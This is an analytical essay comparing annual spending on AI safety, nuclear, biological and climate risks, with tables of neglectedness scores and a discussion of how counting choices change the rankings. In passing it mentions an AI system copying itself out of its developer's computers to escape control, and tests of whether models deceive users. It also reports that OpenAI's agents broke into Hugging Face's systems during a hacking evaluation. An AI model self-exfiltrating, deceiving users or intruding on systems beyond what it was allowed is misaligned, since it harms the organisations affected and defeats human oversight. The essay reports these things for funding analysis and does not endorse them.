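Much larger sums may reach the field over the next decade. PierreChuzeville (2026) modelled the possible amount in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, and stressed that the result was a scenario and not a forecast. The model starts with the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, then estimates how much of that wealth its owners can sell, how quickly they will give the money away and what share will go to AI safety in a strict sense.

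In the base case, annual funding is $0.22 billion in 2025 and $0.41 billion in 2027, then jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. Anthropic's founders supply about $3.7 billion of that and the OpenAI Foundation about $3.2 billion. The jump is sudden because the model assumes both can turn their shares into cash in the same year. In the model, the field could use only about $0.92 billion well in 2028, and about $20 billion in unspent funding would build up by 2032 before the field learned to spend it.

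Changing founder ownership by one percentage point changes the annual total by $326 million, more than the model's entire figure for 2025. Events have also moved faster than the model assumed. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the stake of each of the seven co-founders at more than $20 billion. Together they hold over $140 billion, compared with $78.3 billion in the model's founder pool. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, so some of the money could arrive before 2028 if its owners choose to give it away.

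Entering $6.84 billion as current spending would give a neglectedness score of 2.3, compared with 5.3 for the model's 2025 figure. The three-point drop would come entirely from forecast money that nobody has donated. Someone choosing a career or building an organisation might still take the forecast seriously, since the work will take years and other funders may arrive before it is finished.

### Government institutes

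Public money for AI safety is smaller and harder to express as an annual figure, because governments tend to announce lump sums. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Britain's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million over several years for its Safeguarded AI programme. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and much of that work concerns ordinary product rules.

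These are launch figures, and current annual budgets could be quite different. If the British taskforce's money lasted two years and ARIA's lasts four, the two British sums come to about £65 million a year. Adding the American money brings the total to roughly $100 million a year. A guess of up to $300 million would allow for later increases and for other countries.

Some programmes also mix public and private money. The British institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. If a total already includes foundation grants and company spending, adding the whole project as government spending would count some of that money twice.

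Errors in the government figure matter little once the total includes company money. Raising the government figure from $100 million to $300 million lowers the score of a $4 billion total by less than 0.05 points.

### What companies disclose

The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 how it divides its computing power. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

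Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same 6–12% as going to "safety monitoring", which sounds like watching AI agents for misbehaviour. Soni's wording is probably more accurate, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures the oversight of agents separately from the allocation of computing power. The distinction matters because monitoring agents that do capability research is partly a cost of that research.

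Converting the 6% into dollars takes two more figures, the first of which is the company's computing bill. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If the fourth quarter costs the same, the bill for the year will be about $29 billion.

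The second figure is the share of that bill that goes to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the money went to serving customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economics paper, cites one leading company's 2026 accounts as placing at least 73% of computing costs outside paying customers, which fits Anthropic's filing. The calculation for 2026 is then:

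$$\$29 \text{ billion} \times 73\% \times 6\% \approx \$1.3 \text{ billion}$$

That estimate is more than twice what all the funders in the table gave in 2025. It could be too high, because the 73% may include internal uses that Anthropic doesn't class as research. If research takes half the bill, the estimate falls to about $0.9 billion. It also depends on one week in July being typical of the year. Using 12% for the whole company would double the estimate, but that share covers only the research AI systems did on their own.

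A company's safety spending can rise without any change in its priorities. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was almost four times as large as a year earlier, so if safety had kept a constant 6% share of it, spending on safety computing would also have almost quadrupled.

Anthropic also describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", in a passage that Gan quotes. The company can move chips between research, model development and customers, so the $1.3 billion is an estimate of how it used a shared resource, and no invoice or budget line corresponds to it. Gan's own model assigns 5% of all computing power to safety and 50% to capability research, so safety gets about 9% of research computing. This does not confirm Anthropic's similar figure of 6%, because Gan chose the shares for a scenario and did not measure them.

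#### Other companies and staff

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to publish a comparable share. Epoch AI estimated that these four and Anthropic together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10–15%. If the other four together spend four times as much on research computing as Anthropic, they spend about $84 billion. The table shows how the industry's total depends on the share of that money spent on safety.

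| Safety share at the other four companies | Their safety computing | Total with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.3 billion |
| 1% | $0.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 3% | $2.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 6% | $5.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

Both the fourfold multiple and the shares are guesses, and nobody outside the companies can check them. Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so 6% is more likely to be above the other companies' average than below it.

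Staff costs add to the total. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, but the number who work on safety isn't public. If 1,000 of the few thousand people in the 80,000 Hours estimate work for AI companies and each costs $500,000 a year, they add $0.5 billion a year. Pay in shares makes the cost per person uncertain too. NPR puts Anthropic employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion, an average of more than $40 million each. Whether that counts as spending depends on when and how the company values the shares.

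#### Company promises

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, for work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Headlines often shortened this to 20% of its computing power. Spread evenly, the pledge was 5% of its 2023 computing power each year. You's note puts the growth of OpenAI's computing spending at about threefold a year. If its computing power grew equally fast, 5% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.2% of the 2026 amount.

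OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised share of computing. A count based on announcements would have included billions of dollars of computing that went elsewhere.

Anthropic recently committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The shares may be worth a great deal, but nobody can tell how much will go to AI safety until the fund makes grants. The contribution should therefore be counted as possible future money, like the sums in Chuzeville's model.

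### Five hard cases

Some company work is quite similar to items in the nuclear and climate counts in earlier sections, so the two can be counted the same way. The table matches each type of company work with the closest item in those counts.

| Company work | Nearest match | Where the match appears | Place in the AI count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | A solar farm that pays for itself | Broad climate total, at full cost | Broad total |
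| Keeping models from being stolen | Guarding bomb material | Dedicated nuclear total | Dedicated total |
| Content moderation | Safety of nuclear power stations | Dedicated nuclear total, as a small part | Mostly the broad total |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Monitoring nuclear tests | Dedicated nuclear total | Dedicated total |
| Revenue lost to pauses in training | A coal plant that closes early | Neither total | Left out |

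#### Training models to follow instructions

80,000 Hours lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to give AI systems safe goals. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. Developers use it on most leading models, largely because a model that doesn't follow instructions is hard to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI also train models on written rules, another of the safety methods 80,000 Hours lists.

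Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety training for its models and would have spent $80 million of that anyway to make a good product. The extra-cost method from climate finance would count only $20 million, while the usual climate method would count the full $100 million. Nobody has published the extra cost for any AI company.

The charity also warns that these methods may fail once models become so advanced that people can't judge their answers. That is a reason to discount spending on them more heavily than spending on solar farms, which cut emissions by the same amount however warm the planet gets.

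#### Cybersecurity

A stolen model could run without its developer's safeguards, and an AI system that copied itself out of the company's computers could escape control. 80,000 Hours therefore includes information security among its approaches to technical safety. Companies would protect their models even without these risks, because the models cost billions to develop. But governments also have several reasons to guard bomb material, and the nuclear total includes all of that spending. Counting AI the same way means including spending on protecting models in the dedicated total.

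Ordinary corporate security, such as protecting payroll records, does not count as AI safety spending. It is hard to separate from the security work that does count when a company uses the same engineers and software for both. Much of the cost is wages rather than research computing, so the 6% figure probably misses most of it.

#### Content moderation

Most moderation deals with abuse, fraud and illegal images, which are serious harms with little connection to a catastrophe. Filters that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons are meant to prevent one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed very aggressive biological filtering among choices that had cost the company money. Spending on these filters belongs in the dedicated total for AI, but the filters also protect against engineered pandemics, so a comparison of all four risks should count the spending only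 once.

The nuclear total is a poor precedent for the others. It includes work on power-station safety, but that is at most 6% of the sum, and removing it would hardly change the score. Moderation at the largest internet companies could be a far larger share of an AI total, so including it could distort the score more.

#### Evaluations

Before a model is released, companies and outside groups test whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or deceive its users. Like monitoring nuclear tests and inspecting nuclear sites, this testing looks for danger without removing it. The dedicated nuclear total includes both the monitoring and the inspections.

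Evaluations of how well a model writes code mainly help the company improve and sell the model, so they belong with capability research. The same experiment can serve both safety and capability research. Evaluations can also do harm. According to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. If foundations pay these evaluators, the philanthropic total already includes their salaries.

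#### Revenue lost to pauses

Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI described one pause of two weeks. Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to the Indian Express. Delays like these can cost more than the safety research itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If a two-week pause delayed all of that growth by two weeks, it would reduce a quarter's revenue by about 5.5%, or $0.9 billion.

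This probably overstates the loss. Revenue doesn't depend only on new models, and some sales would only be delayed. A pause would also free up training chips. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, so the company could rent those chips to customers and might even earn more for a while. According to the filing, however, some infrastructure may be poorly suited to the company's needs if they change.

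Neither the nuclear nor the climate total includes anything like the revenue an AI company loses by pausing. The owner of a coal plant that closes early loses years of income, but none of it counts as climate finance. The nuclear total also leaves out the money governments saved by deciding not to build a missile. Including lost revenue for AI alone would make the field look more crowded than the others because it was counted differently. A pause may still reduce the risk more than any grant could, but that benefit would have to be estimated separately.

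### Whether company work belongs in the count

The simplest reason to count company safety work is that it may be most of the relevant effort. Companies have direct access to the newest models, and many of the techniques 80,000 Hours lists have to be applied while training or running them. An outside researcher can suggest a better way to supervise a model but usually can't apply it to a system a company hasn't released.

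Gan's paper roughly illustrates how much could depend on companies' choices. In the model, a company has 18 months to develop AI that outperforms the best human experts, and a catastrophe has a 75% chance of happening if the company works at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety work, mostly at the beginning, lowers the chance to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Over the 18 months, customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. Gan describes these results as a scenario that rests on judgements about risk, so they don't measure how much safety work reduces actual danger. Someone who accepts similar assumptions would still have reason to regard company computing as more important than grants.

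Critics reply that safety work can speed up the development of dangerous systems. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped develop training from human feedback, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT, setting off a wave of investment across the industry. In Gan's model, moving extra chips to safety work from capability research slows the improvement of a company's models, but moving them from customers does not. Two companies could therefore report the same 6% but have quite different effects on the danger. Gan adds that observers can tell computing for training from computing for customers fairly easily, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research.

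An AI company's stated purpose is also a poor test. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Counting money by that purpose would add nearly all of Anthropic's spending to the AI safety total, including the cost of training more powerful models. Stated purpose is a usable test only for individual projects, and outsiders must then rely on how the company classifies them.

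Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads the company's main business plan as AI that improves itself, and notes that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discusses Amodei's list of decisions that went against the company's commercial interest. Besides the filters, the list includes delaying a model called Mythos, supporting a safety law and export controls, and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Most of them gave up revenue rather than spending money, so a spending total misses much of the best evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety.

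For a donor, companies' motives matter less than which work they leave undone. Companies have good reasons to fund training that makes models obedient, but few to fund research on laws that would make them liable for accidents. 80,000 Hours also lists whistleblower protection and international agreements among the useful approaches. A donor could reasonably treat obedience training as crowded and liability law as neglected, even though one total covers both. That total can consistently include projects that a company classes as safety work, because the nuclear total includes agencies with mixed motives and accepts their descriptions of their work. Work that advances safety and capability equally can go in the broad total instead.

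### AI totals and capital spending

| Boundary | Annual total | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted philanthropy | $220 million in 2025 | 5.3 | Low to moderate. Comes from the baseline of Chuzeville's model, which uses a strict definition of AI safety. |
| All philanthropy | $540 million in 2025, or $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | 4.5, or 3.5 | Moderate for 2025, low for 2026. Leaves out AI ethics, and counts some grants twice. |
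| Dedicated total | $2 billion, or up to $9 billion with guesses for other companies | 3.4, or 2.1 | Low. Depends on one company's sample week and on old government figures. |
| Broad total | $12–30 billion | 1.8 to 1.0 | Very low. No published count exists. |

The lower dedicated total is the sum of the 2025 grants, $100 million from governments and Anthropic's $1.3 billion. The higher one is based on the assumption that the other four companies also devote 6% of their research computing to safety, and it includes staff costs, expected grants for 2026 and $300 million from governments. The broad total adds work that helps both safety and capability, assuming it takes 10–20% of the five companies' research computing. The only evidence for this last assumption is Anthropic's statement that some of its work is of this kind.

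The dedicated total is 40 to 180 times the $50 million figure, which lowers the score by 3.2 to 4.5 points. About two points of the change come from growth in philanthropy since 2020. The rest comes mainly from counting company spending, an unknown part of which already existed in 2020 but wasn't counted.

Spending that may raise the risk is far larger. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and a Financial Times tally of their plans came to about $725 billion. The smaller figure is 70 to 325 times the dedicated total.

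Only part of the spending on AI data centres pays for more powerful AI. The leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the rest ran other companies' models and services. Some of the new data centres will also run safety research. Anthropic rents its chips, so its computing bill partly repays cloud companies' investment, and adding the two would count the same hardware twice. A narrower measure of hazard spending is Anthropic's spending on research computing that it doesn't class as safety work, about $20 billion in 2026 on the figures above.

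## How the ranking changes when all four are counted the same way

A commenter on the EA Forum tried to show how neglected AI safety was by comparing the $140 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given to reduce risks from advanced AI with the roughly $500 billion a year that the world put into climate finance. The commenter described the climate money as about 10,000 times as much.

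Dividing the climate figure by the $140 million gives about 3,600, not 10,000, and the two sums were counted differently. The $140 million was everything the foundation had ever given for this purpose. If those grants covered five years, the annual sum was $28 million and the ratio was about 18,000. The $140 million also came from one funder, whereas the climate figure included money from every source. Philanthropists gave AI safety about $570 million in 2025 and give climate change $5–10 billion a year, which is 9 to 18 times as much. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a gap in points is twice the base-ten logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10,000 is 8 points and a ratio of 9 to 18 is about 2.

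Vasco Grilo's comparison of AI with nuclear risk has a milder version of the same problem. He compared $4 billion for nuclear risk, nearly all of it government money, with $114 million for AI safety in 2023. The AI figure consisted of $79.8 million from foundations, the US National Science Foundation and other donors, $32 million from four companies, and $2 million from individuals. The $32 million now looks very small, because Anthropic alone probably spends about $1.3 billion on computing for safety research in 2026. Using a dedicated total for both risks shrinks the gap from 3.1 points to 0.6, although some of that change is real growth since 2023.

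Counts of people can go wrong in the same way. 80,000 Hours says roughly 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, which it calls a tiny number compared with the millions who work on climate change. Those millions presumably include people who install solar panels, but the 1,000 don't include engineers who make ordinary AI products reliable.

### Whether climate change gets ten times as much as pandemics

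The same 80,000 Hours guide says climate change "receives over 10 times more investment" than engineered pandemics. It contains the figures for four versions of that comparison.

| What the comparison counts | Climate | Pandemics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for both | $6–10 billion | $1 billion | 6–10 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Government and grant money for both | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10 | 2.0 |
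| All money for both | $1.6 trillion | $130 billion | 12 | 2.2 |
| All climate finance, but only pandemic money that helps in the worst cases | $1.6 trillion | $1–10 billion | 160–1,600 | 4.4–6.4 |

The statement is true if private climate finance counts, but philanthropy alone gives a ratio of ten at most. The comparison of all money for both is also uncertain, because $130 billion is an upper bound for pandemic spending. Using $50–75 billion instead gives a ratio of 21 to 32.

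The largest ratio depends on an uneven quality adjustment. If the charity divided climate finance by ten, as it did in 2016, the ratio would be 16 to 160. A note in the guide contains the more cautious claim that pandemics are at least five times as neglected as climate change however one compares them. Even that claim can fail at the ends of the ranges for foundation giving, where climate change may get as little as $5 billion a year and biosecurity as much as $2 billion, a ratio of only 2.5.

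The comparison of government and grant money is the most consistent of the four. It comes from a charity's chart that also covers AI, with $1 billion for alignment and control. The charity left out more than $1 trillion of climate finance and used high estimates for pandemics and AI to avoid exaggerating the gaps. The chart doesn't include nuclear risk.

### The four risks side by side

Grants to reduce catastrophic risk have grown so fast that the year chosen for comparison now matters a good deal. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million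 in 2025, then to more than $150 million by September 2026.

The $40 million estimate for grants to prevent biological catastrophe included about $30 million from this foundation. If the other donors still gave about $13 million in 2025, the total that year was close to $80 million. For AI, the $220 million in Chuzeville's model is less than Coefficient Giving's commitments alone, so it is probably an underestimate even under a strict definition of AI safety.

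The rows of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (November 2026 edition) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Most of the funders listed concentrate on extreme risks, so $570 million can serve as both the estimate for all AI philanthropy and the top of the range for targeted philanthropy.

The 2026 figure is much less reliable. A summer edition of the same *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected about $350 million from Longview, but the November edition projects $200 million. The total barely changed because the newer edition adds a planned $100 million from the Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit.

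Counting commitments also overstates a year's work, because some grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Together they add at least $138 million to a count of commitments, but they give the two groups about $58 million a year to spend. If half of the foundation's $1 billion covered three years of work, the $1 billion would fund about $670 million of work a year, and the difference between those two figures is equivalent to 0.35 points.

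Longview doesn't publish the size of its nuclear grants, but its total giving puts a rough ceiling on them. Manifund reports that Longview directed over $75 million to all its causes in 2025, about $60 million of it to AI safety. That leaves roughly $15 million for nuclear weapons and everything else. If all of that went to nuclear weapons, adding the $2 million a year from other funders would bring targeted nuclear philanthropy to at most about $17 million.

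| Risk | Targeted philanthropy | All philanthropy | Dedicated total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $220–570 million (2025) | $570 million (2025), or $1.85 billion expected (2026) | $2–9 billion (2025–26) | $12–30 billion (2026) |
| Nuclear | $2–17 million (2017–25) | $32 million (since 2023) | $3.9–11 billion (mid-2020s) | $10 billion, or $130 billion with weapons (mid-2020s) |
| Biological | $40–80 million (early 2020s to 2025) | $0.5–2 billion (early 2020s) | $7.7–21 billion (2023–25) | $50–75 billion (2023) |
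| Climate | No count, assumed to be at least $1 million | $5–10 billion (about 2024) | $140–185 billion (2024) | $2.0–2.25 trillion (2024) |

The next table converts these sums into neglectedness scores and ranks the risks in each column from most neglected (least money) to least.

| Risk | Targeted philanthropy | All philanthropy | Dedicated total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.3 to 4.5 | 4.5, or 3.5 in 2026 | 3.4 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 1.0 |
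| Nuclear | 9.4 to 7.5 | 7.0 | 2.8 to 1.9 | 2.0, or −0.2 with weapons |
| Biological | 6.8 to 6.2 | 4.6 to 3.4 | 2.2 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 0.2 |
| Climate | 10 or less | 2.6 to 2.0 | −0.3 to −0.5 | −2.6 to −2.7 |
| Order | Nuclear, biological, AI (climate unknown) | Nuclear, AI, biological, climate | AI, nuclear, biological, climate | Nuclear, AI, biological, climate |

### How far the boundary moves a single risk

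Nuclear risk scores 7.0 if the estimator counts $30 million of philanthropy and 2.0 if they count $10 billion from all governments. Both scores cover the same years, and the 5-point difference exceeds the 4-point threshold for a confident ranking.

The score for biological risk changes by about 7 points depending on which spending is counted, from 6.7 on the $43 million that the 2024 researcher first attributed to donors in or near effective altruism to −0.2 on the published $130 billion. With $50–75 billion instead of $130 billion, the change is still more than 6 points. The score for AI changes by just over 4 points between its lowest and highest spending totals, and the score for climate change by about 5 between its grants and its full investment.

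The gaps between different risks in the same column are mostly smaller than this. If the boundary can be chosen separately for each risk, the sums in the table can produce all 24 possible orders of the four risks. For example, climate change looks the most neglected when $5 billion of climate grants is compared with the broad totals for AI, nuclear and biological risk. Few people would accept that comparison. Comparing one foundation's AI grants with all climate finance makes the same mistake, but gives a result that many readers already expect.

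### Grants for nuclear war and grants for AI

In 2020, AI safety and nuclear security each received about $50 million from philanthropists. AI safety now gets about 18 times as much as nuclear security, a gap of 2.5 points. If funders carry out their plans for 2026 and nuclear giving stays flat, AI safety will get nearly 60 times as much.

The nuclear figure would have to be badly wrong to change the order. Even if all $32 million of nuclear philanthropy went to preventing the worst wars and Longview gave another $15 million, the total would be $47 million. AI would still get almost five times as much on its strictest estimate, $220 million. There doesn't seem to be a published total for nuclear philanthropy in 2025 or 2026, so new donors could have narrowed the gap, but to close it they would have had to increase nuclear funding several times over.

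Longview's staffing is much more even than this. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for its Emerging Challenges Fund, counted six AI grantmakers and four nuclear grantmakers going into 2026. These headcounts are a poor guide to spending because a single AI grant can be very large, and Longview has since decided to close the fund. Still, Longview is one of the few funders working on both risks, and it seems to find enough nuclear work to occupy a team of similar size.

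80,000 Hours places nuclear war below its top priorities, even though work on nuclear risk receives little philanthropic funding. One reason is scale, since the charity puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01% over the next hundred years and cites estimates from 0.005% to 1%.

Who gives the money also affects how crowded AI looks to a donor. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the $570 million and accounts for more than half of the 2026 plans. Todd suggested in 2024 that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. On that view, a donor who can fund projects Coefficient Giving turns down should treat AI philanthropy as less crowded than its total implies.

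### AI after company work counts

Excluding company spending, AI risk received about $670 million from donors and governments in 2025. Nuclear risk received at least $3.9 billion, so AI risk was about 1.5 points more neglected. Adding the estimated $1.3 billion that Anthropic spent on safety computing raises the AI total to about $2 billion and cuts the gap to 0.6 points.

That $2 billion combines grants from 2025 with computing from 2026. With the grants expected in 2026, the total is about $3.25 billion, and the gap nearly disappears. If the other four leading companies spend the same share of their computing on safety as Anthropic, AI receives up to $9 billion. That is more than governments' published nuclear budgets, but less than the $11 billion that includes a high guess for Russia and China. AI probably still gets the least dedicated money of the four, but the amount for nuclear risk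 is so close that the order of the two means little.

AI is also the only risk whose dedicated total includes company money. Vaccine makers and biotechnology firms spend some of their own money on pandemics, and this is probably part of the $29 billion that the 2024 researcher left for companies, universities and partnerships. If a tenth of that sum were company money aimed at pandemics, the biological total would rise from $7.7 billion to $10.6 billion, and AI's lead over biological risk would grow by 0.3 points. Few companies pay to prevent a nuclear war, so the same adjustment would barely change the nuclear total. Nobody has measured how much extra companies pay for clean energy out of concern for the climate.

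In the broad column, AI receives $12–30 billion and nuclear risk receives $10 billion. The nuclear figure is almost certainly too low, because a broad total should include all dedicated spending and $10 billion is less than the top of the dedicated range. Adding the very rough $7 billion that nuclear-armed countries may spend on command, control and communications gives $17 billion, which is within the AI range. If the full cost of the arsenals is counted, nuclear risk rises to $130 billion and AI becomes the least funded of the four.

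### Orders that hold and orders that flip

Climate change receives more than any other risk in all three columns that have figures. Its lead is narrow in philanthropy, where $5 billion of climate grants could be only 2.5 times biosecurity's $2 billion. In the broad column, climate change receives at least 15 times as much as any other risk, even with nuclear weapons included.

Only the column without a climate figure could have a completely different order. If only research on extreme warming counts as aimed at catastrophe, climate change may receive no more money than nuclear war. If every grant that cuts emissions counts, climate change receives $5–10 billion and ranks first in every column.

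Nuclear risk receives less money than biological risk in every column if weapons budgets are excluded. Including them reverses the order in the broad column. Without them, the gap is at least 2.4 points for all philanthropy but only about 0.6 points for the dedicated totals.

AI's position changes most. It gets more targeted philanthropy than nuclear or biological risk, and it gets the least dedicated money. AI and biological risk change places between those columns:

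| Boundary | AI compared with biological risk |
|---|---|
| Targeted philanthropy | AI less neglected by 0.9 to 2.3 points |
| All philanthropy, 2025 | Between level and AI more neglected by 1.1 points |
| Dedicated total | AI more neglected by 0.7 to 1.2 points |
| Broad total | AI more neglected by 0.4 to 1.6 points |

The dedicated row compares low estimates with low ones and high estimates with high ones, because the high estimates all include guesses about countries or companies that publish no figures. Philanthropy in 2026 could also reverse the order, because AI's expected $1.85 billion is well above biosecurity's $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's grants allow a more consistent comparison, since one foundation classified and dated them all. In 2024 and 2025 it committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity, a gap of 1.5 points.

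Nuclear risk and climate change are the only pair of risks that reliably differ by at least 4 points in more than one column. Nuclear risk is 4.4 to 5.0 points more neglected than climate change for all philanthropy, and about 4.6 points more for the broad total without weapons. People cite the gap between AI and climate change far more often, but it is about 2 points for philanthropy in 2025 and 2.4 to 3.9 for dedicated money. It exceeds 4 only in the broad column, and only if AI's total is near the bottom of its range.

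### Work that belongs to two risks

An AI model that helped someone design a dangerous virus would create both an AI risk and a biological one, so money spent on preventing this could be counted under either. According to the 2024 biosecurity estimate, donors gave roughly $1–10 million a year to work that openly targets this kind of misuse, and more was probably in AI safety budgets, which the estimate didn't cover.

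The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme has four areas, one of which is biological defence. Manifund credits the foundation with $250 million of AI safety giving in 2026. If the foundation split that money equally among the four areas, about $62 million would go to biological defence. Moving that $62 million from the AI total to the biological one would raise AI's score by only 0.03 points, but it would lower the score for biological grants aimed at catastrophe by about 0.3, because the biological total is much smaller.

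To avoid counting such money twice, an estimator can put it in the same category as the harm it is meant to prevent. If the deaths from an AI-assisted pandemic count toward the importance score for biological risk, money spent to prevent them belongs in the biological total. If they count toward the score for AI risk, the money belongs in the AI total. An estimator who counts the same deaths in both scores has to include the money in both totals, and then can't add the totals together. The 80,000 Hours chart follows this rule fairly well, since its AI figure covers only alignment and control, and engineered viruses are counted in its pandemic figure.

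Relabelling is unlikely to reverse the ranking of targeted grants. Coefficient Giving would have to reclassify $143 million of its 2025 AI commitments, about 41% of them, to make its AI and biosecurity giving equal.

Government budgets have similar overlaps, but these affect the scores less. Moving half of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's $1 billion from nuclear to biological risk changes each score by less than 0.15 points.

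Money is harder to divide between risks when one can cause another. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which Russia threatens to attack first because it fears the United States is about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI. An agreement that slowed the AI race would make that war less likely, and a working hotline between the two governments would make an AI crisis less dangerous. Most of this diplomacy isn't labelled as spending on either risk, so neither dedicated total includes it.

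### Subtracting hazard spending

Some spending makes a risk worse, and one option is to subtract it from the spending that reduces the risk. Subtracting is easiest to accept for rival campaigns that cancel each other out.

The next table extends that reasoning to all hazard spending. The narrower AI row covers only the research computing that five leading companies don't use for safety. It relies on the guess that Anthropic's four main rivals together spend four times as much as Anthropic does.

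| Risk | Hazard spending per year | Dedicated total minus hazard spending | Hazard dollars per dedicated dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all infrastructure | $650–725 billion | −$640 billion to −$720 billion | 70–360 |
| AI, research computing only | About $100 billion | −$90 billion to −$100 billion | 11–50 |
| Nuclear | $119 billion | −$108 billion to −$115 billion | 11–31 |
| Climate | $1.2 trillion | −$1.0 trillion to −$1.1 trillion | 6–9 |
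| Biological | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown |

Subtracting hazard spending from protective spending gives a negative number for every total except the broad climate one, and the neglectedness formula can't score negative numbers because they have no logarithm. Ranking the risks by the size of the shortfall would make climate change look the most neglected of the three with figures. Dividing hazard spending by protective spending would instead make AI look the most neglected and climate change the least. The broad climate total is $0.8–1.05 trillion after subtraction, and its score rises from about −2.6 to between −1.8 and −2.0.

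A better reason to keep hazard spending out of the neglectedness term is that it doesn't use up opportunities that a safety donor might fund. A company that trains a more powerful model may make a catastrophe more likely, which belongs in the importance term. If doubling investment in AI raised the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, the importance score would rise by 0.6 points, and an extra $1 million would still add 0.05% to a safety budget of $2 billion. Lowering the safety total as well would count the same investment twice.

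The sums are doubtful too, because some of the money in each one probably adds no danger.

Hazard spending can still affect the count by making protective work more expensive. AI companies compete with safety groups for researchers and chips. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to plan for larger computing budgets and salaries high enough to attract the best people. Some of the growth in AI safety grants therefore goes to higher prices for the same staff and equipment, so the dollar totals overstate how much the work has grown. Higher prices have probably affected nuclear policy research much less.

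Nobody knows what spending to subtract for biological risk. Any state programme to build biological weapons would be secret, because an international treaty bans them. Much of the rest of the danger comes from cheaper tools for reading and writing DNA, which have also made vaccines faster to develop. If all spending on those tools were counted as hazard spending, it would far exceed the biological total. Every published estimate counts none of it, which makes biological risk look like the only one of the four that no industry adds to.
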